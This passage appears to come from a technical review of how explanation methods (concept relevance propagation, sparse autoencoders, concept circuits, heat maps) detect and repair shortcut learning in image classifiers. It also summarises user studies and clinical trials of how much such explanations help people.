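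Next, the team took one of these channels, number 361, and searched for other classes in which it was relevant. Pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers had similar watermarks, often too faint to notice, and the network was using the channel to recognise all of these classes. But the channel was also relevant for pumas, where it responded to the whiskers, and for spider webs, where it responded to the web.

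The heat map located a band on one photograph. CRP suggested which feature the network was using, and also revealed other classes with the same shortcut and legitimate uses of the same channel. Achtibat and colleagues warn that deleting the channel altogether might make the network worse at recognizing pumas and webs.

### Rewriting the activations

Channel 361 shows why single channels can be hard to interpret. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes a common explanation, *superposition*. A network may represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. These directions overlap, so one unit responds in several unrelated contexts.

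*Dictionary methods* try to replace the units with a better list of directions. CRAFT, a method from 2023, cuts pictures of one class into crops and puts the activations of each crop into a row of a table $A$. It then looks for two smaller tables, without negative numbers, whose product is close to the original:

$$A\approx UW$$

Each row of $W$ is a direction that is a candidate concept, and $U$ records how much of each concept every crop contains. The crops with the most of a concept show the auditor what it might be. CRAFT measures importance by varying the amounts of the concepts and tracking the class score. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) groups CRAFT with CRP as methods that show what a concept looks like and how much it contributes but do not name it.

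A *sparse autoencoder* usually produces a much longer list. It is a small second network, trained on the activations of the first. An encoder rewrites the activations $x$ as a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. Training minimises the average of

$$\|x-f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x))\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|f_{\text{enc}}(x)\|_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Many newer versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

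This preference for few features is an assumption, and it can be wrong. Suppose a layer has two channels, and the autoencoder has learned three directions: $(1,0)$ for a chest drain, $(0,1)$ for a monitor wire, and $(0.71,0.71)$ for printed text. A film produces the activations $(2,2)$. The autoencoder could describe them as 2 units of drain and 2 of wire, with a penalty of $4\lambda$, or as 2.83 units of text, with a penalty of $2.83\lambda$. Both rebuild the activations almost perfectly, so the autoencoder selects text, which has the lower penalty. If the film really shows a drain and a wire, this description is wrong despite the accurate reconstruction. Real layers have hundreds of channels, which should make such coincidences rarer.

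Some evidence suggests that the features are often sensible. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained autoencoders on the activations of DINOv3, a vision foundation model, without specifying which concepts to find. On a collection of labelled scenes, their features matched the known concepts better than those of three older techniques, including a relative of CRAFT's factorisation, on almost every measure. The test covered only concepts that people had already labelled, so it doesn't show how well the features capture others.

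### Looking for shortcuts without a suspect

An autoencoder may produce thousands of features, too many for a person to inspect one by one. SemanticLens automates part of the work. For each unit $k$ of a network, it collects the pictures that activate the unit most and crops them to the relevant part. It passes the crops, $\mathcal{E}_k$, through a foundation model $\mathcal{F}$ such as CLIP and averages the results:

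$$\vartheta_k=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{E}_k}\mathcal{F}(x)$$

CLIP represents text and pictures in the same space, so an auditor can type "watermark" and retrieve the units whose averages lie closest to it. The auditor can also supply lists of valid and spurious concepts. SemanticLens compares every unit with both lists and identifies those that match neither. This is its main advantage over TCAV, because the unmatched units may encode a shortcut that nobody thought to list.

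The result depends on CLIP, which responded to printed logos in the truck test, so a small caption in the crops might dominate a unit's description. Averaging is also risky for a unit like channel 361, because the average of watermarks and whiskers may resemble neither. Dreyer and colleagues include a measure of how mixed a unit's examples are, which could flag such cases.

A language model can examine the features instead. Fel and colleagues tried this on a collapsed-lung classifier that used the activations of RAD-DINO, a foundation model for X-rays. Half of the 1,152 training films showed both a collapsed lung and a chest drain, and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. The team trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated the two groups. Claude Opus 5.5 then described what each feature highlighted and scored how likely it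 was to be a spurious cue.

The model received no drain labels, but it described several features as drains crossing the chest. It also identified monitor leads near the shoulders, text printed along the top border, and a black strip at the bottom edge.

The team had selected these features because they separated the training films, which doesn't prove that the classifier used them. They therefore retrained it while penalising its dependence on directions built from the suspect features. With ordinary training, the classifier's accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of collapse and drain was 33.3%. Training on a balanced set of films gave 56.0%, and several versions of the new method matched or exceeded that.

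So the list probably contained cues that mattered, though the experiment can't show which. The best versions suppressed several directions at once, and each combination had only 25 test patients. The team also built the directions from films in a set it had balanced using drain labels, which an auditor might not have.

A third approach examines how features influence one another. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, studied vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them through many layers. They trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate part of the network's computation in every layer. Its features form a *concept circuit*, a diagram in which arrows lead from earlier concepts to the later ones they affect. For a feature $s$ in one layer and a feature $t$ in a later one, the basic strength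 of the arrow is

$$w_{s\to t}=\Big\langle \sum_{l} W^{s,l}_{\text{dec}},\; W^{t}_{\text{enc}}\Big\rangle$$

The sum is everything that $s$ writes to the layers in between, and the product measures how well this matches the pattern that activates $t$. These weights are the same for every picture. Unrelated features can have a large weight by accident, so the researchers multiply each weight by how often the two features are active together.

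To find shortcuts, researchers pick a feature that strongly supports a class, such as "freight car", and look for earlier features that have a strong arrow to that feature but rarely appear with it in pictures of the class. They found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Both match shortcuts that an earlier study found in ImageNet models.

Unlike SpRAy, which groups heat maps by location, the circuit links concepts, so it could in principle separate graffiti from the painted metal underneath.

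However, the rule classes a feature as genuine if it has a strong arrow and often appears with the class, so it would accept a chest drain in an archive where most images of collapsed lungs show one. Chen and colleagues try to avoid this by combining pictures from three collections, but that helps only if the collections don't all share the same bias. The rule could also reject a genuine feature that is rarely visible, such as a marking that shows only when a bird faces the camera.

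Similar methods work on text. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which Chen and colleagues cite, Marks and others trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The researchers examined the sparse features that most affected the classifier's answers and switched off those that responded to gender. The classifier then relied much less on gender and more on profession. Switching off features is more selective than hiding words, because hiding a word like "actress" removes the profession as well as the gender.

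### When the label is wrong

A name based on a feature's strongest examples is only a guess. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented translation model. In its training text, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One unit causes the model to choose the masculine Spanish word for "the", and all the unit's examples fit both "doctor" and "man". If the unit responds to "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias, but if it responds to "man", the model is expressing a gender given in the sentence. More examples from the same text can't show which word the unit responds to, but sentences about female doctors and male nurses can.

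In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) report a case with the same gap. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects in pictures, and found a feature that responded strongly to hands. This feature was often active when the model reported a knife or a phone, even in pictures where the object was missing or hard to make out. The researchers suggest the model may use the hand as a shortcut.

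They named the feature by looking at its top examples and didn't switch it off. It might respond to hands, to a gripping pose, or to any small object in front of a palm. An auditor could test these possibilities with pictures of open hands, gloved hands and phones lying on a table. If "hand" is the right name, the feature should respond to the open hand but not to the phone on the table. Examples that activate the feature weakly or moderately are useful too, because they may show other things it responds to. The auditor would still have to switch the feature off to find out whether the model depends on it.

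### Channels with more than one job

In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) measured how cleanly networks separate a shortcut from the proper evidence. In their skin-cancer pictures, nearly half of the benign cases showed a coloured calibration patch, but none of the malignant ones did. For each unit in the last layer before the output, they made a Grad-CAM map and calculated how much of the map's hottest area lay on the patch.

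In a convolutional network, some units focused consistently on the patch, others focused consistently on the skin lesion, and still others shifted between the two from picture to picture. In vision transformers, the researchers had more trouble finding a clear set of units that responded only to the shortcut.

Removing the patch-focused units raised accuracy on malignant pictures with an added patch only slightly, from 37% to 40%. When the team retrained the last layer on balanced data, accuracy was 51% without the removal and 56% with it. Le and colleagues conclude that the remaining units still carry some of the shortcut.

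Their score measures location, though, so a unit that shifts between patch and lesion might still respond to only one feature, such as a round brown area, that occurs in both places. Changing the patch's colour without moving it would help show whether the unit responds to one feature or two. If a unit mixes features, a sparse autoencoder may separate them, and the auditor can then check whether each new feature responds to only one of the edits.

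### Present but unused

A bird classifier may encode the background in its activations and still base its answer on the bird, so finding a feature in the activations doesn't prove that the classifier uses it.

TCAV goes further by measuring how the class score responds to a concept. But in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) point out that this sensitivity doesn't show whether the concept is necessary or sufficient for the answer. Their method erases concepts from the activations and reruns the rest of the network. It searches for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the answer when all others on a list are erased, and the smallest sets whose removal changes the answer.

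For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was enough to keep the answer "ship". For others, the researchers had to erase two signals together, a positive one for "bay" and a negative one for "countryside". They would have missed this pair if they had erased one concept at a time.

The auditor still has to supply the list of concepts, although a text description is enough to create each one. Erasing one concept may also weaken others that lie in similar directions, as Canizales and colleagues acknowledge. A control helps here. Chen and colleagues replaced the ten most important features in a class's circuit with their average activations and compared the result with removing random features. These are the accuracies over 50 ImageNet classes:

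| Network | Nothing removed | Random features removed | Top circuit features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 22% |
| DINO | 76% | 73% | 62% |
| Transformer trained with labels | 70% | 66% | 44% |

The large drops in the last column show that the circuits contain features the networks use. Random removal raised CLIP's accuracy by six points, so an auditor shouldn't conclude much from a change of that size.

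The team also removed features to test whether a classifier built on CLIP was using the background as a shortcut. The classifier correctly identified only 48% of waterbirds photographed on land. When the researchers removed the features that appeared in its circuits for one kind of background but not the other, accuracy rose to 71%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features lowered it to 22%, so the improvement didn't come from simply disturbing the network. But the method needed pictures sorted by background, so someone had to have identified the shortcut already.

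### Features that change with the data

A sparse autoencoder learns from the activations that a particular set of inputs produces. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing requests, found in a language model using chat-style text, that did not carry over to ordinary web text. They also report that the finer concepts an autoencoder recovers depend on its training data. Both findings come from language models, so we can't infer from them how often the problem occurs in image classifiers, but there is no obvious reason it wouldn't occur there.

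The risk is greatest when two features always occur together. An autoencoder trained on films in which every collapsed lung has a drain might learn a single feature for both. If an auditor removed that feature, the classifier would lose real evidence of disease along with the shortcut. At a hospital that takes its films before inserting the drain, the same feature might respond weakly or not at all.

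A partial remedy is to train the autoencoder on a broader collection that includes drains without collapses and collapses without drains. The auditor should then check, on films from the hospital that will use the classifier, that the feature still responds to drains and that removing it still changes the disease score in the same direction. If either test fails, the auditor can't assume that the classifier has stopped using drains, because the network may represent them with another feature on the new films. Editing a drain out of some of those films would directly test whether the classifier relies on it, whichever feature represents it.

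## What people can learn from each kind of explanation

Even if a sparse autoencoder isolates a chest drain perfectly, an auditor looking at its example films could mistake the drain for a rib. Several teams have tested how well people interpret explanations by comparing those who see one with those who don't.

### Predicting the model's answers

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) reasoned that someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. They recruited 1,150 people online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Some participants also saw a heat map for each picture they studied. Nobody saw maps during the tests, because a map might reveal the answer.

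Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's answer for picture $x$. Let $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ be the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ pictures with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ the prediction of a person who has studied the same pictures without them. The *utility* of the explanation is

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\big)}$$

A utility of 1 means that the explanation made no difference. In one task, people who had studied five pictures with Grad-CAM maps predicted 77.6% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.7% for people without maps, so the utility was 1.39. Over all three rounds, it was 1.34.

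That classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. It had answered half of the pictures wrongly, so knowing about dogs wasn't enough to predict its answers. The second task used two families of leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which an ImageNet network often confused. These are the overall utility scores, with a control map that marks striking parts of the picture without using the classifier at all:

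| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad clearly helped people with the huskies and wolves. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients clearly helped with the leaves, but the improvement was smaller. No map helped with the foxes. Of these five methods, the plain gradient did worst on the huskies and wolves but tied for best on the leaves, so a method's success on one task is a poor predictor of its success on another.

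A good score doesn't prove that a participant has identified the feature. If the snowy test pictures are also the pale ones, a participant who thinks the classifier responds to pale pictures will score as well as one who has correctly identified the snow.

### Why the maps failed on foxes

Colin and colleagues suspected that maps fail when people need to know which feature the network uses, not just where that feature is. If the maps highlight snow for one class and grass for the other, anyone can see the difference. But if they highlight the ears of two similar foxes, people may not be able to tell what about the ears the network is using.

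To test this, the researchers measured how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, using software designed to approximate human judgements of similarity. The maps were less useful when the regions looked more alike. All six methods they tested highlighted very similar regions on the two kinds of fox.

The team also tested whether the maps failed on foxes because they were less accurate or too complicated. Pixel flipping, which checks accuracy, gave no sign that the fox maps were less accurate, and the maps that did well on that check were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. Complexity, which the team estimated from how well the maps compressed as image files, didn't explain the failure either.

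This supports the team's suspicion, but the evidence is correlational and comes from only three datasets. The fox task differed from the others in more than similarity. The researchers chose the two foxes because the network often misclassified them, and its errors may not follow any rule people could learn from fifteen pictures. Researchers could test the suspicion more directly by giving all participants the same fox pictures and maps and telling a random half which feature of the ears the network uses.

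### Showing people the concept

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) came close to this test in *CRAFT*. They repeated the three tasks with concepts, shown as sets of example crops, and maps of where each concept occurred in a picture. On huskies and wolves, the utility was 1.53, and participants predicted 97% of the answers correctly in the second round. With the crops alone, it was 1.38, close to Grad-CAM's 1.34. Knowing the place and knowing the content therefore helped about equally on this task, and knowing both helped more. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the team reused Colin's figures for the heat maps and for people without explanations.

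On leaves, CRAFT scored 1.15, barely above the best heat maps. On foxes it scored 0.87, so people did worse with the concepts than with no explanation. If people had failed on the foxes only because heat maps don't show what the network uses, the concepts should have helped. The crops for the two foxes may also have looked alike, or CRAFT may have found the wrong concepts. The network may also have had no simple rule, although people without explanations predicted about 60% of its answers.

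Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the test with 465 people, replacing the leaves with otters and beavers, and got rather different numbers. They tested their method from *VisionLogic*, which links an internal feature to a region only if blurring the region switches the feature off. It was significantly more useful than CRAFT and ACE, the automated concept test, on the dogs and on the otters and beavers. On foxes, people without explanations again did best.

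Those people, however, predicted 84% to 89% of the fox answers, so even a perfect explanation could have had a utility of only about 1.17. In Colin's study, people without explanations predicted only 59% to 62%. The two fox tasks can't have been equally difficult, so the second result only weakly confirms the first. ACE also scored 1.15 on huskies and wolves in the CRAFT study but only 1.01 in the VisionLogic study. Utility scores seem to depend heavily on the pictures, the network and the people without explanations, so rankings within one study are safer than comparisons between studies.

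Other experiments test only whether people can recognise a concept. In a CRAFT experiment, people had to spot the odd one out among five crops, and machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people saw a highlighted concept and chose the best match from five candidates. These tests show whether a concept is coherent, which an auditor needs to know. But someone could get every answer right without learning whether the network uses the concept.

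### Checking a known suspect

The user study of Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) set an easier task. Achtibat and colleagues trained two networks, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the picture. They showed participants pictures with the border, together with an explanation from one of the networks, and asked whether the border had influenced the answer. There were 25 people for each kind of explanation, recruited from the general public. The table shows the results for three of the five methods:

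| Explanation | Correctly said the border mattered | Correctly said it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. CRP did best by a clear margin, but its users still blamed the border in 27.4% of the cases where it made no difference. If 10 out of 100 networks used such a border, CRP users would, at these rates, correctly flag about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 25 of the others. An auditor would still have to edit out the border to find out which of the flagged networks use it.

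Participants' impressions did not reliably indicate how well they performed. Users of integrated gradients did little better than chance but reported the highest confidence, about 77%. CRP users were almost as confident, at about 76%, but rated their explanations the least clear. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, the method CRP is based on, received the best ratings for clarity.

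This study doesn't show that CRP helps people identify a feature. A border is defined partly by its location, so participants only had to decide whether the evidence lay at the edge of the picture. They didn't have to know whether the network responded to the border's blackness, its thickness or its straight inner edges. They also knew about the border beforehand. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the results and that the method still needs testing on unexplored behaviour. A harder version could use a grey border and a black one of the same width, and ask participants which one the network had learned.

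### Choosing among features in the same place

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) describes generated pictures that deliberately put several features in one place. The pictures show two imaginary animals built from blocks. "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved inwards, and "Stretchy" has them moved outwards. The blocks can be red or blue, cubic or round, so colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

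The researchers made colour useful for pictures with ambiguous legs. They also made the clear Peekies mostly cubic and the clear Stretchies mostly round. They then changed one attribute at a time to measure what the trained network used. It relied mainly on the legs, less on colour and less still on shape.

Participants rated five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network. They didn't have to think of the attributes themselves. One group saw a simple grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's score, without any further explanation. Another saw counterfactual images, which showed each animal changing as the score rose or fell. A third saw concepts, presented as example pictures with highlighted regions. The team recruited 240 people and kept 192 after checking their written answers. This is how often each group was right:

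| Attribute | Correct answer | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background colour | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Neither kind of explanation was significantly better than the grid overall. Counterfactuals did help people recognise the role of colour, but they also led to more mistakes about the background, which the counterfactual images changed very slightly. Twenty-one people noticed this change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. Even a tiny change to something irrelevant can therefore mislead people.

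The concept group did worse than guessing on every attribute. Many participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal. One participant wrote that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation", the same ambiguity that an ordinary heat map leaves.

One objection to the scoring is that people had good reason to call posture relevant, if a model relies on any feature that changes its output. Changing the animal's bend, which is part of its posture, reversed 3.6% of the network's answers, close to the 3.9% reversed by changing the shape. However, changing the shape pushed the network's score in a fairly consistent direction, while changing the bend pushed it either way.

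The difference in tasks partly explains why concepts did poorly in Sixt's study while CRAFT succeeded on huskies and wolves. The husky and wolf classifier used the background, which is separate from the animal and easy to recognise in a crop, but colour and shape in the block animals can't be cropped apart. Sixt's concepts also came from a different factorisation method and were only weakly correlated with the network's score. Together, the two studies suggest that concepts help when the example pictures isolate the feature and can do harm when they don't.

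Counterfactuals did better in an experiment with 118 non-experts, described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, where they scored higher than two kinds of heat map on understanding, trust and satisfaction. This is compatible with Sixt's result, because a heat map is easier to beat than a well-organised grid of pictures and scores.

### Describing a model in one's own words

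An auditor facing an unknown shortcut has no list of attributes to choose from. In Adebayo's study of planted shortcuts, most participants who received no warning didn't reject the faulty model. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested people with machine-learning experience, who are closer to professional auditors. They compared two networks meant to detect trains and buses. The researchers had trained one on wrong labels, so it detected cars, vans and trucks instead.

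Participants judged which network was more likely to be right about each picture. Without explanations, they chose correctly 67.8% of the time. With artificial "oracle" maps, designed to point to the correct choice, they reached 75.6%, a gain that could be due to chance. The oracle maps did seem to help people describe the fault. When asked how the networks differed, 41.7% of those who saw them mentioned false alarms on cars, compared with 16.7% of those without explanations and 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

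In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a network's answer. Of those without maps, 83.3% noticed that blurring didn't change the answer if the network had found no train or bus in the original, compared with 12.5% of those with ordinary maps. One of the participants with ordinary maps instead thought the network had trouble with vehicles seen from certain angles. Im and colleagues suggest that people with maps concentrated on individual pictures and overlooked the pattern. The study was too small to detect modest improvements, but it shows that people can describe a model better without making better decisions about it.

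The opposite can happen too. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used line graphs and a simulated classifier that followed a known rule about the peaks and troughs in one region. More correct explanations didn't always lead to better predictions. The paper also notes that participants could predict well without fully understanding the rule, by learning which class goes with the highlighted shape. Asking people both to predict the model's output and to describe its rule would catch both kinds of partial understanding.

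### Clinicians

Clinical studies usually measure whether an explanation improves the doctor's own diagnosis. The results are mostly disappointing. In a study that the review of clinical methods rates as reliable, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The last improvement wasn't significant. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of genetic syndromes, also found no extra benefit from explanations on average.

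Explanations that compare a scan with earlier examples don't necessarily work better. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound. Seeing the model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations based on typical examples didn't reduce it significantly further, and some clinicians did worse, but the group became more confident.

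These studies tested whether explanations made a usually helpful model more helpful, but an explanation matters more when the model is wrong. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that half trusted false AI diagnoses across the visual and written explanations tested. The survey had no comparison group that saw no explanation, so we can't tell whether the explanations made physicians more or less likely to trust a false diagnosis.

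A randomised trial with 457 clinicians tested AI models with and without heat maps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the participants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure and were right about 73% of the time on their own. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. Deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

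The trial didn't ask clinicians what the biased models were using, so some may have noticed the problem and still followed the advice. But for the model that used age, the heat map only highlighted areas of low bone density. A clinician had to recognise that the bone density was low, connect that with old age, and then realise that the model was predicting pneumonia from age. A plain statement that the model gives higher pneumonia scores to patients over 80 would have made these steps unnecessary, but the trial tested only heat maps.

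## What repair attempts show about the diagnosis

Suppose the developers of the age-biased pneumonia model see that its heat map highlights the bones, conclude that the model depends on bone density, and cover the bones. If the model can also estimate age from the heart or the large blood vessels, it will keep giving patients over 80 higher pneumonia scores. The developers would then have good reason to think that "bone density" was too narrow a diagnosis.

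A repair can test a diagnosis in this way if the developers judge the repair by the model's answers. An attempt to repair COVID-19 classifiers showed that a heat map that looks better afterwards isn't enough.

### Cutting out the lungs

If a classifier uses evidence outside the lungs, the obvious repair is to remove everything outside them. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, using 2,678 chest X-rays from eight sources. The X-rays showed COVID-19, other kinds of pneumonia or normal lungs. They trained a network to outline the lungs, removed the rest of each X-ray, and trained new classifiers on what was left.

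The heat maps improved when the films were cropped to the lungs. Averaged over the test films, the maps of classifiers trained on whole films were often hottest in the upper corners, where hospitals print annotations. After cropping, the outline of the lungs was visible in every averaged map. The best F1 score for COVID-19, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.94 to 0.83. We would expect a fall if the classifiers had lost a shortcut, but cropping also removed the part of the lung that overlaps the heart, so they may have lost some real evidence too.

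The team then trained networks to identify which collection a film came from. The networks' F1 score was 0.93 with whole films and 0.78 with the lungs alone. For films from the RSNA collection, which supplied most of the normal cases, the lungs-only score was 0.91. A COVID-19 classifier given only the lungs could therefore still use the source as a clue, and its heat map would lie on the lungs.

Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that the source and the diagnosis were hard to separate. Most COVID-19 films came from one repository, so a network could partly identify the source by recognising the disease. Testing source recognition on healthy films alone would remove that ambiguity. In another experiment, classifiers trained on COVID-19 cases from some sources recognised cases from others, with an AUC of up to 0.9. They had probably learned some real signs of the disease, although both halves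 of the experiment used RSNA films as negatives.

### What a mask leaves in place

Masking removes pixels, but a diffuse feature is present in the pixels that remain. If one hospital's films are 10% brighter everywhere, the lungs are still 10% brighter after someone has blacked out the rest.

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) used pictures of handwritten digits, which are normally white on black, and coloured 20% of the training examples of one digit. The networks were about 99% accurate on test pictures with the same pattern, but some fell to about 10% when the team coloured every test picture. Masking the background would not have helped, because the colour was on the digit.

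The team repaired the networks by training them further with the same colour on 20% of the examples of *every* digit, so that colour no longer predicted the answer. The networks then did almost as well on fully coloured test sets as on ordinary ones. This repair required knowing which feature the networks used, but not where it was.

A shortcut can also be a property of the object itself. Delzer and Bender used microscope pictures of ovarian follicles, the small sacs in which eggs develop, to test whether a network could tell dormant follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells. Growing follicles also tend to be larger, and a mask that keeps the follicle can't hide its size. The surrounding tissue in these pictures was already masked, and the network's accuracy was still only 48% on the worst of the four combinations of stage and size.

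### Penalising the heat map

A gentler repair leaves the picture whole and discourages the network from using part of it. During training, the developer adds a penalty for heat in the forbidden area. In its basic form, the quantity that training minimises is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{i \in M} a_i(x)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification error, $M$ is the set of pixels outside the lungs, $a_i(x)$ is the heat on pixel $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Right for the Right Reasons, a 2017 method, uses this kind of penalty. Someone has to mark the area outside the lungs in the training images, but the trained network can take unmarked films.

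Penalizing the map may not reduce the classifier's reliance on the tag. For example, if the score is $\min(2x, 1)$, where $x$ is the tag's brightness, the score is flat around $x=1$. A penalty on the gradient is then 0, but removing the tag (setting $x=0$) still lowers the score by 1.

Anders and colleagues object more generally that training against a heat map can't guarantee that the network stops using a feature, because other researchers had altered networks to produce almost arbitrary maps without changing their predictions. A developer who checks the result with the same kind of map could see what looks like a perfect repair while the network still relies on the feature. The penalty also covers only the area outside the lungs, so it doesn't discourage the network from using a chest drain or a scanner's contrast inside them.

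### Suppressing a direction

If a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, a developer can try to remove it there. Anders and colleagues call their version *Projective Class Artifact Compensation*, or P-ClArC. They collect pictures of one class with and without the feature and use them to estimate a direction $v$ of length 1. They then insert a step into the network that replaces the activations $a$ with

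$$h(a) = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - z)$$

where $z$ is the average activation for pictures without the feature. This gives every picture the same amount of the feature, namely the average amount in pictures that lack it. The basic method needs no retraining.

Suppose one channel responds to chest drains and another to collapsed lungs. A film has activations $(2,3)$, and the average for films without a drain is $(0,1)$. The repair replaces the film's component along the estimated drain direction with the average's component. If the estimate is correct, $(1,0)$, the result is $(0,3)$, so the repair removes the drain signal and keeps the evidence of a collapse. If the estimate is $(0.8, 0.6)$, the result is $(-0.24, 1.32)$, so the repair also removes more than half of the evidence of a collapse.

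The example pictures can easily produce a direction like that. Some ImageNet photographs of stoles, a kind of shawl, had rounded corners, and all of these showed the same person in the same blue stole. The examples of "rounded corners" were therefore also examples of that stole. When Anders and colleagues suppressed "rounded corners" in an early layer, heat on the corners decreased. When they suppressed it in a later layer, heat decreased on the stole and increased on the corners.

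Another network, which classified faces as male or female, used shirt collars as a sign of "male". Suppressing the collar direction also reduced the heat on visible ears, which often appeared in the same photographs, and it didn't reliably reduce the heat on collars in women's photographs. The heat maps could show that the direction was badly chosen because collars and ears are in different places. They would be much less useful if the unwanted feature were the colour of the collar.

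The team also tested the method by adding a direction to the activations and then suppressing it. For coloured plasters in skin-lesion pictures, suppressing the direction restored the network's original confidence almost exactly. But the test used the same direction for both steps, so it would also succeed if the direction stood for something other than plasters. The team recognised this and used heat maps to check what the direction represented.

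### Reweighting the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) assumes that the network has already learned the proper evidence but gives it too little weight. The developer collects equal numbers of pictures from every *group* (each combination of label and shortcut) and retrains only the last layer on them. When the shortcut is a drain, the four groups are films with both a collapsed lung and a drain, films with only a collapsed lung, films with only a drain, and films with neither.

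Le and colleagues applied DFR to their skin-cancer network, which used coloured calibration patches as a sign of a benign lesion. Worst-group accuracy rose from 37% to 71%, and 80% of the last layer's weights became zero. For a bird classifier that used the background, worst-group accuracy rose from 46% to 82%.

After DFR, the remaining units' average overlap with the patch hardly changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. It should have fallen if DFR worked by discarding the units that focused on the shortcut. A pruning method that also removed connections in earlier layers had a similar accuracy, 73%, but reduced the overlap to 0.18. Le and colleagues conclude that DFR changes how the network combines its features without truly removing what it has learned about the shortcut.

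That conclusion is about what the network encodes. The rise in accuracy still shows that the network's answers depended less on the patch, and the answers matter most to a patient. But information about the patch remains in the network, and later retraining on biased data could make it rely on the patch again.

### Retraining on counterfactual images

*Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CFKD) finds the shortcut and produces the training pictures for the repair in one process. A diffusion model edits each training picture until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then judges whether the true class has changed too.

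If the generator erases the drain from an X-ray of a collapsed lung and the classifier switches to "healthy", a radiologist can see that the lung is still collapsed. The edited X-ray goes into the training data labelled "collapsed", adding a rare and useful example of a collapse without a drain. If the generator had reinflated the lung instead, the radiologist would agree with the classifier's new answer, and the method would discard the X-ray. Progress is measured by the share of edits on which the teacher, here the radiologist, agrees with the classifier.

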